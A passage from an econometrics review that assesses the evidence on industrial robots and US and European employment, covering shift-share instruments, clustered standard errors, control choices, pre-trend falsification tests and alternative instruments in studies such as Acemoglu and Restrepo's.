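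In *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations*, Ferman (2026) instead examines how badly the existing methods perform in the robot study. He keeps the real outcomes and the shares of the nineteen industries and draws random shifts, as in the placebo exercise above. He uses unweighted regressions because state clustering is less reliable in weighted ones, which is a reason to doubt the small standard errors in the weighted baseline. Tests clustered by state find a false effect in 33.0% of the draws.

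Ferman shows that this number is probably too high. If robots did reduce employment in car towns, the real outcomes include that loss, which looks like an unexplained shock shared by those towns. When he first subtracts the estimated effect of robots, the rate falls to 25.6%. With outcomes from before robots spread, the rate is 5.9%, or 4.9% after the same kind of subtraction, both about what a sound test should give.

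Ferman suggests that zones with similar industries may have shared few shocks before robots arrived, and that robots may later have had different effects in different places. State clustering would then be adequate for testing whether robots had any effect, but would understate the uncertainty about the size of the average effect. The same pattern would appear if car towns suffered a common shock after 1990 that was unrelated to robots. In that case the estimate would also be biased. The simulations cannot show which explanation is right.

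The reassuring figures from the earlier period are also weak evidence. Ferman generates data with the robot study's shares and a shared shock strong enough to raise the true rate of false positives to about 15%. His check detects the problem in only 60% of cases, or 46% if he first subtracts the estimated effect. For the Chinese import study, which has 395 industries, the detection rate is around 80%. Ferman suggests averaging the check over several earlier periods, but this helps only if the shocks in those periods resembled the shocks in the robot years.

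The exposure-robust methods do worse, giving false positives in up to 54.7% of the draws in the robot study and in a study of Brazilian trade with twenty industries. They work well in the Chinese import study, so Ferman recommends them for Chinese imports but finds no method that is clearly reliable for robots.

His 25.6% rejection rate still gives a rough guide to the uncertainty. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a test that rejects 25.6% of the time instead of the intended 5% has standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.7. Applying this factor to the unweighted long-differences estimate of −0.516 raises the standard error from 0.118 to about 0.20 and gives a 95% interval from −0.12 to −0.91. The interval still excludes zero, but the size of the effect becomes very uncertain. In the weighted regression with all controls, the same factor would raise the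 standard error for industries other than cars from 0.117 to about 0.20. The coefficient of −0.370 would then be less than two standard errors from zero, so the evidence that robots reduce employment outside the car industry would no longer be statistically significant.

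## Adding controls for other shocks

Corrected standard errors allow for shocks common to zones with similar industries, but they do not remove the bias that arises if those shocks fell mainly on zones with many robots. A control variable can remove the bias from a shock if a researcher can measure that shock.

### What a control does in a regression on changes

Let y(c, t) be the employment ratio of zone c in year t, R(c, t) its robots per thousand workers, and X(c) a trait of the zone in 1990, such as its share of graduates. Suppose that

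y(c, t) = α(c) + β R(c, t) + λ(t) X(c) + u(c, t)

where α(c) is everything permanent about the zone and λ(t) is how much the trait matters for employment in year t. Subtracting the 1990 equation from the 2007 one gives

Δy(c) = β ΔR(c) + [λ(2007) − λ(1990)] X(c) + Δu(c)

Differencing removes the permanent effect of a zone's graduate share, X(c), on employment. The regression still controls for X(c) only because that effect may have changed over time. The coefficient on X(c) measures how the employment trend varies with the graduate share.

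Leaving out a control changes the estimate by a simple amount:

b without X − b with X = δ × ρ

Here δ is the effect of X on the employment change, and ρ is how much X rises with each unit of robot exposure, both with the other controls held constant. If either is zero, adding X as a control makes no difference, so leaving out even a very large shock may not bias the estimate. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the rise in Chinese imports lowered the employment-to-population ratio by about one percentage point, 2.5 times the loss they attribute to robots. But controlling for these imports barely changes the robot estimate, because Chinese competition and robots mostly affected different places.

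### The controls step by step

Acemoglu and Restrepo add their controls in four steps. The table gives the reduced-form coefficients after each step, with standard errors in parentheses. Employment effects are in percentage points and wage effects in percent.

| Controls added | Employment, long differences | Variation explained | Employment, stacked differences | Hourly wages, long differences |
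|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census divisions | −0.445 (0.094) | 27% | −0.625 (0.092) | −1.220 (0.163) |
| Demographics | −0.414 (0.076) | 46% | −0.591 (0.076) | −1.017 (0.126) |
| Industry shares | −0.434 (0.057) | 66% | −0.525 (0.059) | −0.874 (0.134) |
| Chinese imports and routine jobs | −0.448 (0.059) | 67% | −0.551 (0.052) | −0.884 (0.132) |

Controlling for census division gives each of the nine regions its own trend, so the regression compares Detroit with other places around the Great Lakes and not with the fast-growing South. The estimates also hold when each state has its own trend.

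The demographic controls are the zone's 1990 population, its shares of women and of people over 65, and its mix of education levels and races. The industry controls are the shares of jobs in manufacturing and in light manufacturing (textiles, paper and printing), and the share of manufacturing workers who are women. The last step adds the growth of Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007 and the share of routine jobs, whose tasks follow fixed rules that computers and other machines can carry out.

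Adding the controls raises the explained variation from 27% to 67%, but the employment estimate in long differences stays between −0.414 and −0.448. One reason the estimate changes little is that the most and least exposed zones were alike in most of the traits that Acemoglu and Restrepo compare, and differed significantly only in the three industry shares.

Unmeasured influences must resemble the measured ones for this kind of stability to suggest that they would not matter either, and a slump in demand for American cars does not resemble a difference in age or education. The other columns are also less stable. The wage estimate shrinks by 28% and the stacked employment estimate by 12%. Even in the stable column, two large changes cancel each other out.

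### The dispute over light manufacturing

When Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out the share of light manufacturing, their employment estimate is about 30% smaller in magnitude, which would put the baseline near −0.31, but it remains negative and statistically significant. No other control in their main regression has as large a reported effect on the employment estimate.

The regression without any industry shares gives −0.414. Adding the overall manufacturing share therefore seems to move the estimate towards zero, and adding the light manufacturing share seems to move it back. This makes sense if factory towns of all kinds were losing jobs. Without a control for manufacturing, the regression attributes part of that decline to robots. With the control, it compares car towns mainly with other factory towns, some of which were textile towns in steep decline.

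This example uses three hypothetical towns with equal manufacturing shares. One robot per thousand workers lowers employment by 0.4 points in every town, and textile mills also lose 2 points for reasons unrelated to robots.

| Town | Exposure to robots | Loss from robots | Other loss | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6 | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Machinery | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Textiles | 1 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

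The two towns with low exposure lose 1.4 points on average, and the car town loses 2.4. Dividing this one-point gap by the five-robot difference in exposure gives an estimate of −0.2, half the true effect. With a separate trend for textile towns, the regression compares the car town with the machinery town and recovers −0.4.

Acemoglu and Restrepo defend the control on the grounds that the industries it covers were shrinking for reasons other than robots. Value added in these industries fell between 1992 and 2007.

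One concern is that the choice of industries depends on how they fared. Acemoglu and Restrepo single out industries that adopted few robots and did badly, and removing poor performers from the low-robot group is bound to make robots look worse. The car industry also had troubles unrelated to robots, such as its union disputes, but unlike the industries they single out, it gets no trend of its own in the main regression. Giving it one would remove most of the variation in exposure. The control also leaves eleven industries for the comparison within manufacturing, and the design already depends heavily on one of them.

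The industry data offer some support for the control. Across the nineteen industries, one more robot per thousand workers goes with 1.97% lower employment growth from 1993 to 2007 (standard error 0.65). Controlling for Chinese imports and separate trends for manufacturing and light manufacturing reduces this to 0.75% (0.35). Acemoglu and Restrepo then replace the light manufacturing trend with measured causes of decline, such as the growth of an industry's value added or how easily firms can move its tasks abroad. The results are broadly similar, though the estimate is larger when they control for value added. So the negative relationship across industries does not depend on singling out two industries, but these regressions have only nineteen observations and do not show how the substitutes would affect the estimate across zones.

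Altindag and colleagues include the same control in their study of disability applications from 2004 to 2016, where it matters little (coefficient 0.10, standard error 0.39). Their study covers a different outcome and a later period, when many textile mills had already closed, so it does not settle how the control should relate to employment in the 1990s.

Including light manufacturing is the better choice, because a known decline in textile towns would otherwise make robots look less harmful. But this depends on a judgement about two industries, and a reader who rejects it should take −0.31 as the estimate. If the first stage stayed the same, dividing by its coefficient of 1.15 would give a loss of about 0.27 points per American robot per thousand workers, instead of 0.39.

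### How far robots coincide with other shocks

For each industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo correlate European robot adoption with other changes that affected American jobs.

| Other shock | All 19 industries | 13 manufacturing industries |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | 0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mexican imports | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Offshoring of intermediate goods | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| Tasks that firms could move abroad | −0.26 | −0.41 |
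| Routine tasks | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Growth of total capital | −0.37 | 0.22 |
| Growth of IT capital | −0.17 | 0.23 |

Leaving Chinese imports out of the regression would make robots look less harmful, because the two are negatively correlated within manufacturing. Mexican imports are positively correlated with robots across all industries, so leaving them out would have the opposite effect.

None of the fourteen correlations differs significantly from zero, but with so few industries each estimate is very uncertain. For a correlation of 0.31, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67.

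Shocks can overlap more or less across places than across industries, because the overlap across places also depends on where each industry is located. In an earlier draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo report population-weighted correlations across commuting zones. Exposure to robots has a correlation of 0.05 with both exposure to Chinese imports and offshoring, but 0.28 with routine jobs and 0.43 with Mexican imports. After adjustment for other controls, the last two fall to 0.11 and 0.26.

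Mexican imports are the trade shock most likely to distort the robot estimate, and the main regression does not control for them. The North American Free Trade Agreement came into force in 1994, just as the robot data begin, and car production in Mexico grew afterward. A car town in Ohio could lose jobs both to robots and to a plant in Mexico in the same decade.

In the published article, Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the robot estimates are similar when they control for exposure to Mexican imports, for offshoring, and for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. These checks make it unlikely that the best-known trade shocks explain the whole estimate. But they cannot separate the shocks cleanly, because a measure of Mexican competition that is highest in car towns differs from robot exposure only through the other industries, which contribute little to the estimate.

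### Capital, computers and output

Other technology could have reduced employment in the same places. Acemoglu and Restrepo also build shift-share measures from growth in each industry's total capital, IT capital (computers and related equipment) and value added, and include them in the regression one at a time.

| Control added | Robots, long differences, weighted | Coefficient on the control | Robots, stacked differences, unweighted |
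|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.448 (0.059) | | −0.743 (0.092) |
| Total capital | −0.435 (0.056) | 0.025 (0.020) | −0.601 (0.083) |
| IT capital | −0.445 (0.058) | 0.006 (0.009) | −0.734 (0.092) |
| Value added | −0.483 (0.061) | 0.060 (0.013) | −0.782 (0.087) |

Adding these controls hardly changes the baseline estimate. The largest effect is in the unweighted stacked regression, where controlling for total capital shrinks the robot estimate by about a fifth. The coefficient on capital there is positive, so exposed zones must have been concentrated in industries whose capital grew slowly, and part of their job losses was associated with that slow investment.

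Acemoglu and Restrepo also use the table to test their theory's prediction that robots displace workers and ordinary capital does not. The coefficients on capital and IT capital are positive or close to zero, which is consistent with this prediction. However, these measures use American growth rates without an instrument, which weakens the evidence. An industry with booming demand both invests and hires, so capital could have a positive coefficient even if some machines displaced workers.

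The controls also measure other automation only coarsely. Computer-controlled machine tools, for example, would appear mainly in total capital, together with buildings and ordinary equipment. Because total capital combines machines that replace workers with machines that do not, controlling for it can miss the effect of the machines that do.

### Letting a procedure choose the controls

A researcher who chooses controls by hand can, even unintentionally, keep those that give a strong result. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also use LASSO, the least absolute shrinkage and selection operator, to choose from a large set of candidates. LASSO picks coefficients that minimise

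Σ (outcome − prediction)² + penalty × Σ |coefficient|

The penalty makes each variable costly to include, so the procedure sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero and drops them.

Their version follows a method by Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2014), which first selects the variables that predict the change in employment and, separately, those that predict exposure to robots. It then runs an ordinary regression that controls for every variable on either list. Both lists are necessary because a variable that predicts employment only moderately can still cause a large bias if it is closely related to exposure. In the formula δ × ρ, the first list is meant to include variables with a large δ and the second those with a large ρ.

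LASSO selects controls very similar to those in the main regressions, and the resulting estimates are close to the baseline. This reduces the concern about hand-picked controls. But LASSO can only choose among the candidates it is given, so it does not address unmeasured shocks. It also does not distinguish candidates that cause employment changes from those that result from robots.

### Controls that robots themselves change

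Controlling for a variable that robots affect, such as value added, removes part of the effect that the regression should measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that one more robot per thousand workers is associated with value added growing 0.128 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.061), as one would expect if robots make production cheaper. Holding value added constant therefore removes some of the productivity effect and leaves mostly the displacement effect.

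This may explain why the estimate becomes more negative, from −0.448 to −0.483. If robots caused the extra output growth, −0.448 is the right estimate of their effect on employment, and the difference of 0.035 points is employment that came from higher output. If the growth had other causes, such as rising demand for cars, −0.483 is closer to the true effect. The regression gives the same two estimates in both cases, but they are so close that the choice hardly matters here.

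Another of their checks has the same problem because it controls for changes in a zone's demographic mix over the same years. If young workers leave a town after its plant automates, the town's age structure is partly a result of robots, just as its car employment is. Robots could even affect Chinese imports, since an American industry that automates may lose less of its market to China. Adding imports and routine jobs together moves the employment estimate only from −0.434 to −0.448, so any such distortion is likely to be small.

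Measuring controls before the period under study is safer. Altindag and colleagues mostly do this. For outcomes from 2004 to 2016, they use population shares from 2000, the growth of Chinese imports from 1990 to 2000 and the unemployment rate in 2004. This does not solve the problem completely, because robots installed in the 1990s may already have affected unemployment in 2004.

### Shares that do not add up to one

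Leaving out a necessary control can also create a bias, even if robot growth is random across industries. Suppose the instrument covers only some industries, and let S(c) be their total share of jobs in zone c. With ḡ as their average robot growth, the instrument splits into two parts:

z(c) = ḡ × S(c) + Σ s(c, i) × [g(i) − ḡ]

The first part depends only on the total share of a zone's jobs in the covered industries, while the second depends on which of those industries the zone has. Manufacturing industries gained seven robots per thousand workers on average, so in an instrument limited to manufacturing, a zone with 30% of its jobs in factories would get 2.1 from the first part and a zone with 10% would get 0.7. That gap of 1.4 is larger than the gap in exposure between Pittsburgh and Omaha, and it doesn't reflect which industries automated. If manufacturing was shrinking for other reasons,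 the estimated effect of robots would include those job losses.

In the robot data the nineteen shares add up to about one, but most robots are in manufacturing, so the manufacturing share takes the place of S(c). Altindag and colleagues control for both the manufacturing share and the share of jobs in industries that the IFR covers. In their first stage, a manufacturing share ten percentage points higher is associated with about one more robot per thousand workers in US exposure, even with the instrument included.

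Borusyak and colleagues advise against the alternative of rescaling the shares so that they add up to one in every zone. A resort whose only factory is a small car plant would then have a car share of 100%, the same as a town where every factory makes cars. The instrument would predict many robots in a place that got very few, which would weaken the first stage.

With stacked differences, average robot growth ḡ differs between periods, and so does the first part of the instrument. Borusyak and colleagues therefore recommend a separate coefficient on the sum of shares for each period. Acemoglu and Restrepo list the manufacturing share among the controls in their stacked regressions, but no interaction with the period. If there is none, the regression assumes that manufacturing towns had the same trend before and after 2000. But American manufacturing employment fell by only a few percent in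 the 1990s and by about a fifth from 2000 to 2007, and robot adoption sped up at the same time. The estimated effect of robots could then include part of the later decline.

This could help explain why the stacked estimate of −0.551 is larger than the long-differences estimate of −0.448. The separate regression for 2000 to 2007, which gives the manufacturing share its own coefficient, implies a reduced form of only −0.44. It could also have inflated the estimates from specifications with zone trends, including the outlying −1.007, because a steady trend for each zone cannot absorb an accelerating decline. Interacting the manufacturing share with the period would test both explanations.

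## Falsification tests on earlier periods and other industries

Economists use falsification tests to look for shocks that the controls miss. These tests apply the same design to periods or industries where robots could not have had an effect, so the estimate should be zero. If employment in car towns was already falling behind before 1990, or if the later losses extended to factories that bought few robots, the main estimate probably includes the effects of something other than robots.

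### Employment before robots spread

Acemoglu and Restrepo regress the change in each zone's employment-to-population ratio from 1970 to 1990 on its exposure to robots from 1993 to 2007. They scale the twenty-year change to fourteen years to make the coefficient comparable with the main estimate, and take the demographic and industry controls from 1970. A nonzero coefficient would indicate a pre-trend, meaning that more and less exposed zones were on different paths before robots spread.

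The table shows the falsification results beside the main estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column gives the size of pre-trend that each test would detect 80% of the time, about 2.8 standard errors.

| Sample and weights | Estimate, 1970–1990 | 95% interval | Main estimate, 1990–2007 | Detectable pre-trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zones, weighted | 0.006 (0.070) | −0.13 to 0.14 | −0.448 | 0.20 |
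| Without the ten most exposed zones, weighted | −0.158 (0.174) | −0.50 to 0.18 | −0.572 | 0.49 |
| All zones, unweighted | −0.217 (0.151) | −0.51 to 0.08 | −0.516 | 0.42 |

The weighted test's interval ends at −0.13, so a decline that began before 1990 and continued at the same pace could explain less than a third of the main estimate.

The unweighted interval extends almost to the main estimate of −0.516, so the data barely rule out that exposed places were losing jobs as fast in the 1970s and 1980s as they did later. If the true pre-trend were half the size of the main estimate, the unweighted test would fail to detect it about 60% of the time. The reassuring weighted result mainly reflects Detroit and other large cities, so a pre-trend in small industrial towns could have gone unnoticed.

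The wage results are more reassuring. In the weighted regression, one more robot per thousand workers is associated with 0.15% higher wage growth between 1970 and 1990 (standard error 0.24), compared with a fall of 0.88% afterwards. The confidence interval for the earlier period excludes the main wage estimate in all three versions. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find no pre-trends in manufacturing employment, unemployment or the share of people outside the labour force.

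Two features of the test make it harder to interpret. First, it compares only the end points, so a slump in car towns in the early 1980s followed by a recovery would leave the twenty-year change near zero. Second, American firms already had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, and they added about one more per thousand by 2007. If the early robots went to the same industries as the later ones and each eliminated as many jobs, the expected coefficient for 1970 to 1990 is 0.4 × 0.7 × −0.448, or about −0.13. The unweighted estimate of −0.217 is close to that, so part of it could be an early effect of robots. This calculation is crude, but Borusyak and colleagues note more generally that shares are more likely to pass a pre-trend test if no similar shocks occurred in the past.

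### Why passing is weak evidence

The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that such tests often have too little power to detect a real difference in trends, and that even exactly parallel trends before an event do not guarantee parallel trends afterwards. A test on data from 1970 to 1990 could not detect the effects of Mexican car plants built after the 1994 trade agreement, or of any trouble among American carmakers that began only after 2000.

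Using the test as a filter can also worsen bias. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows that when trends are not parallel, the samples that pass tend to give especially biased estimates, though filtering does no harm when trends are parallel.

In the robot study, the same measurement error could hide a pre-trend and increase the bias, because the 1990 employment figures are both the end of the earlier period and the start of the later one. Suppose that robots have no effect and that employment falls steadily by 0.2 points per unit of exposure every fourteen years. By chance, the 1990 census overstates employment in exposed towns by enough to hide the earlier decline. The test then finds no pre-trend, but the later decline is measured from too high a level and appears to be 0.4 points instead of 0.2, which doubles the bias.

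*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulates a treatment that has no effect while the two groups drift apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period. Researchers who skipped the pre-trend test would find a false effect in 72% of samples. Among samples that pass the test, the rate is 25%, which is much lower but still five times the intended 5%.

*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes requiring researchers to show that any difference in pre-trends is too small to matter, rather than merely fail to find one. An imprecise test then fails instead of passing. Applied to data from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2004 study of police and crime, the method casts doubt on the estimated effect, because differences in trends too small for the usual tests to detect could explain it.

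With a single coefficient, the usual form of this test rules out pre-trends outside a 90% confidence interval. In the weighted robot regression, it rules out pre-trends larger than 0.12 points in either direction, or 27% of the main estimate. The limit rises to 0.44 points without the ten most exposed zones, and to 0.47 points, or 90% of the main estimate, without weights. A reader who considers a pre-trend of up to a third of the main estimate negligible would accept the weighted design and reject the other two.

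The weighted interval would include zero only if exposed zones had a separate decline of at least 0.33 points per robot after 1990, nearly three times the largest earlier decline that the data allow. For the unweighted estimate, a decline of 0.29 points would be enough, which is well within the range that the earlier data allow.

All of these intervals use standard errors clustered by state. Ferman's simulations suggest that these standard errors are more reliable in regressions on the years before robots spread than in the main regressions.

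### Controlling for the past

Acemoglu and Restrepo also rerun the main regression with two controls for earlier decline, one at a time. The first is a shift-share measure of exposure to shrinking industries, built from each industry's national employment decline between 1970 and 1990 and its share of local jobs in 1970. The second is the zone's own change in the employment ratio between 1970 and 1990.

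| Sample and weights | Main estimate | With exposure to declining industries | With the zone's own past change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zones, weighted | −0.448 (0.059) | −0.411 (0.049) | −0.449 (0.060) |
| Without the ten most exposed zones, weighted | −0.572 (0.138) | −0.492 (0.138) | −0.587 (0.132) |
| All zones, unweighted | −0.516 (0.118) | −0.395 (0.100) | −0.551 (0.123) |

Controlling for declining industries shrinks the weighted estimate by 8% and the unweighted estimate by 23%, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's description of the estimates as unaffected is fair only for the weighted regression. Zones with more of the declining industries also lost more jobs after 1990, so part of the unweighted estimate reflects older industrial decline. With the control, the unweighted estimate is still about four standard errors from zero. The control cannot account for industries that began to shrink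 only in the 1990s.

Controlling for a zone's past change in its employment ratio barely affects the estimates, and where it does, it makes them slightly larger. If exposed zones had only been continuing an earlier decline, the control should have made the estimates smaller. In the unweighted regression, the control moves the estimate by 0.035, and regressing the past change on exposure gives a coefficient of roughly −0.217. Together these imply that a zone whose employment ratio rose by one point more than elsewhere before 1990 saw it rise about 0.16 points less afterwards, so past trends seem to have faded or reversed rather than continued. The 0.16 figure is approximate because the two regressions take their other controls from different years.

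This is a reason not to subtract the pre-trend from the main estimate. For the unweighted regression, subtracting it would give −0.516 + 0.217, or −0.30, with a standard error of about 0.19 if the two estimates are independent, so the result would no longer differ significantly from zero. But the subtraction assumes that the earlier trends continued in full, and there is little evidence for that in the data. The evidence that the trends reversed is not conclusive either, because errors in the 1990 census figures can look like a reversal. If a zone's 1990 employment is overstated, the zone seems to gain jobs before that year and lose them after it.

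### Tests across industries and regions

If the design relies on the shifts, robot growth should be unrelated to earlier conditions in the industries themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no significant relation between an industry's robot adoption and its earlier growth in employment or in its wage bill, for all workers or for production workers alone. But with nineteen industries, the test would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more. With nearly 400 industries, as in the study of Chinese imports, it would reliably detect a correlation of 0.14.

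In the import study, Borusyak and colleagues also find that the shifts, the growth of Chinese imports in each industry, are unrelated to the industry's skill intensity, average wages or investment in computers. Robot growth would fail a similar test on the mix of occupations, because it closely follows the share of jobs with tasks that robots can do. That is expected, but other machines that replace manual workers would spread to many of the same industries.

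If the design relies on the shares, those with the largest Rotemberg weights should each pass the test, because imbalances in different industries can cancel out in the instrument. Borusyak and colleagues cite a study of immigration and wages in which the 1980 share of immigrants from Mexico passed but the share from the Philippines failed. For robots, the share to test is the car industry's.

Altindag and colleagues test for earlier trends in their study of disability applications. Zones with more car workers in 1970 had no different trend in applications between 1994 and 2003, with or without the controls, and the estimates are less than half a standard error from zero. They also apply the whole design to those years. One more robot per thousand workers is associated with 2.5 more applications per 100,000 residents (standard error 5.6), compared with 8.2 fewer in the main estimate for 2004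 to 2016.

The pre-trend estimate is too imprecise to rule out a pre-trend as large as the main effect. Its 95% interval, −8.5 to 13.5, includes the main estimate, and the test would detect a pre-trend of that size only about 31% of the time. The earlier change covers nine years and the main one twelve, and converting the earlier change to twelve years widens its interval to between −11 and 18.

The test years are also awkward because they overlap with the instrument's. The instrument uses European robot growth from 1994 to 2004, when American factories were adding robots too. If robots reduce disability applications, some of the effect should already have appeared between 1994 and 2003. An estimate near zero could mean that there was no pre-trend, that early robots had no effect on applications, or that a pre-trend and an early effect cancelled out.

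Another balance test compares regions at the start of the period. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, in *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, relate five traits of 402 German local labour markets in 1994 to the robot exposure that the design predicts for the next twenty years. Unemployment and the shares of skilled and unskilled workers are not significantly related to predicted exposure. Income per head is slightly higher in more exposed regions, but that difference disappears with the controls. Manufacturing's share of employment is 0.66 percentage points higher for each additional predicted robot per thousand workers.

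The significance of that last relation depends on the standard error, which is 0.076 with clustering by region and 0.464 with the exposure-robust method of Adão and colleagues. The estimate is almost nine standard errors from zero with the first method and fewer than two with the second. Larger standard errors are cautious for a main estimate, but they make a balance test easier to pass. Dauth and colleagues rightly control for nine broad industry shares anyway. They find much the same pattern with regional traits from 1978 and 1984. In further checks they control for earlier trends in manufacturing, which matters more because the outcome is a change.

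### Which jobs disappeared

Another test uses the period when robots were being adopted and checks whether the job losses occurred in industries where robots could have caused them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the effect of exposure on employment separately for each industry. The losses are largest in the industries that adopted many robots: cars, plastics and chemicals, metal products, basic metals, electronics, and food and drink. They find no significant effect in the rest of manufacturing.

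Factories in industries that bought few robots serve as a placebo group. They are in the same towns as the car plants and face the same local taxes, wages and housing markets, so a local shock that hurt all manufacturers should have reduced their employment too. But a fall in demand for American cars would also cut jobs at car plants and not at furniture factories, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of robots from that of other shocks to the industries that bought them.

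Employment also fell mainly in the occupations expected to lose jobs to robots, including machinists, assemblers, welders, material handlers and others in routine manual work. A slump in car sales would reduce employment in these occupations too, since they make up much of a car plant's workforce. A sharper test would compare occupations within the same plants, because a slump should also reduce the number of maintenance workers and engineers, whom robots do not replace.

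Value added grew in the industries that adopted robots, which is evidence against a slump in demand. Labour's share of that value added fell by 0.8 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers (standard error 0.28), as expected if robots or other labour-saving machinery were taking over tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also find job losses in construction, retail and personal services, which use hardly any robots. They interpret these losses as local spillovers from factory workers' lost pay. Other results fit this account. House prices, rents and wage income fell in exposed zones, while income from other sources did not change significantly. The employment ratio fell by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 for women, and the women's losses were more pronounced outside manufacturing.

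The same losses could reflect a general slump in places that happened to have car plants. The spillover account makes this hard to test, because it predicts losses in industries that would otherwise serve as placebos. A furniture factory that sells nationwide is a better placebo than a hairdresser, because its sales depend little on local incomes. Stable employment in low-robot manufacturing is therefore evidence against a slump that hit every employer, but it does not rule out one confined to local businesses, such as a housing bust. Timing could separate the two explanations. Under the spillover account, shops and builders should cut jobs after the factories do, and more deeply where factory payrolls fell most. In a local slump, they could cut first. The regressions cannot show this order, because they measure changes over seven years or more.

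## Trying a different instrument

Besides running falsification tests, which apply the same instrument to a different outcome or period, researchers can estimate the effect on the same outcome with a different instrument. If two instruments move robot use for unrelated reasons and give the same estimate, a shock that affects only one of them is unlikely to have produced the result. In robot studies, however, many of the alternative instruments are the European instrument with one detail changed.

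### Variations on the European instrument

Acemoglu and Restrepo rebuild their instrument in several ways. Some versions average robot penetration over all nine European countries with long records, or over the EURO5 and Germany, which the baseline omits because it was so far ahead in adopting robots. Other versions use the rise in robots per worker without adjusting for output growth, weight each industry's robots by their average price, or replace the 1970 job shares with those of 1990. The estimated effect on employment is negative in every version.

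These checks address weaknesses in the data. The result might have depended, for example, on leaving out Europe's largest user of robots or on the output figures for electronics. But the wider sets of countries bring in poorer data. EU KLEMS has no employment figures for Norway, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use the industry mix of Denmark, Finland and Sweden instead. Spain adds little new information because its rapid adoption of robots was in car plants.

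The checks are much less useful for detecting a hidden shock to the car industry. Using a different set of countries or counting robots differently changes the Rotemberg weights, but not the estimate that each industry's share would give on its own. If robots had spread twice as fast in every European industry, the two-stage estimate would be the same.

Suppose the car share alone gives an estimate of −0.46, the other industries together give −0.37, and cars have a weight of 88%. The overall estimate is then −0.449. Average robot prices differ by no more than a factor of two between industries, so weighting by price can at most double robot growth in other industries relative to cars. Doubling it would lower the weight on cars to 79% and change the estimate to −0.441. If 0.10 of the car estimate came from a slump in car sales, the two overall estimates would be biased by 0.088 and 0.079,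 even though they differ by only 0.008.

Changing the shares is a somewhat different check, because it also changes the estimate for each industry. With 1990 shares, the instrument reflects the industries a zone had when the robots arrived. But Detroit was a car town in both years, so the comparison between car towns and other places remains.

### Jobs that robots could do

In *Robots at Work*, their 2015 slides for a study published in 2018, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels noted that robots per hour worked had risen by 150% in developed countries. To explain which industries adopted robots, they use a different source of variation, the work people did in each industry before robots spread. One instrument is the share of an industry's hours in occupations that robots could replace, and the other is the share of its tasks that require reaching and handling.

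Both instruments come from American data for 1980, so a shock in the 1990s cannot have influenced them. They could still be invalid, because industries with a lot of manual work may have changed for other reasons, such as offshoring or other machinery. They are also not entirely separate from the European instrument, because European adoption closely follows the replaceability index.

Graetz and Michaels compare industries within countries from 1993 to 2007. They find that robots raised productivity and wages, lowered output prices and reduced the share of hours worked by low-skilled people, with no fall in total employment. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis with the original code. They argue that the results come from comparing manufacturing with industries that hardly use robots (agriculture, mining, construction, utilities, and education and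 research). Those five industries gained an average of 0.084 robots per million hours worked, compared with 1.967 in manufacturing.

Graetz and Michaels make this worse by measuring robot adoption with each industry's rank in robot growth, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, instead of the growth itself. The step from the 5th percentile to the median therefore counts as much as the step from the median to the 95th, although the first is 0.087 robots per million hours and the second is 7.823, almost 90 times as large.

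The table shows how the instrumental variable estimates change when Bekhtiar and colleagues keep only the nine manufacturing industries. Each figure is the effect of moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Standard errors are in parentheses. The last row gives the first-stage coefficient from the productivity regressions.

| Outcome | Replaceable hours, all 14 industries | Replaceable hours, manufacturing | Reaching and handling, all 14 industries | Reaching and handling, manufacturing |
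|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity (log points) | 1.051 (0.380) | 0.210 (0.454) | 1.020 (0.421) | −0.990 (0.851) |
| Hourly wages | 0.087 (0.021) | −0.008 (0.016) | 0.118 (0.031) | −0.047 (0.039) |
| Low-skilled share of hours | −8.59 (2.68) | 0.84 (1.09) | −8.87 (3.56) | 2.04 (2.76) |
| First stage | 1.203 (0.182) | 2.564 (0.464) | 2.141 (0.448) | −4.466 (1.604) |

The reaching-and-handling instrument fails in the last column. Within manufacturing, industries with more reaching and handling moved down the ranking of robot adoption, the opposite of what one would expect for tasks that robots typically do. An instrument has to push robot use in the same direction everywhere, a condition called monotonicity. The reaching-and-handling instrument predicts adoption only because factories involve more reaching and handling than offices or farms do, and factories also bought the robots.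 Bekhtiar and colleagues advise against using it with the IFR data.

The replaceability instrument remains usable, since its first stage is positive in both samples. The positive wage effect and the fall in low-skilled work disappear in the manufacturing sample, where the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects of the original size. For productivity, the manufacturing estimate is 0.210, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 1.10. This interval includes the full-sample estimate of 1.051, so nine industries are too few to confirm or rule out the productivity gain.

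When Bekhtiar and colleagues also control for the age structure of each industry's workforce, the productivity gain returns in manufacturing, at 0.616 (standard error 0.295), about half the estimate of 1.203 for all industries. The published article is correspondingly milder than the draft. *Robots at work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner 2024) concludes that the original results depend partly on the sample, and that restricting it to industries that use robots halves the effect on labour productivity. For 2008 to 2015, the draft finds no significant productivity effect in either sample.

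Studies of commuting zones largely avoid this problem by controlling for each zone's manufacturing share. An equivalent control in the cross-country regressions would remove most of the variation that Graetz and Michaels rely on.

### Japan and the German instrument

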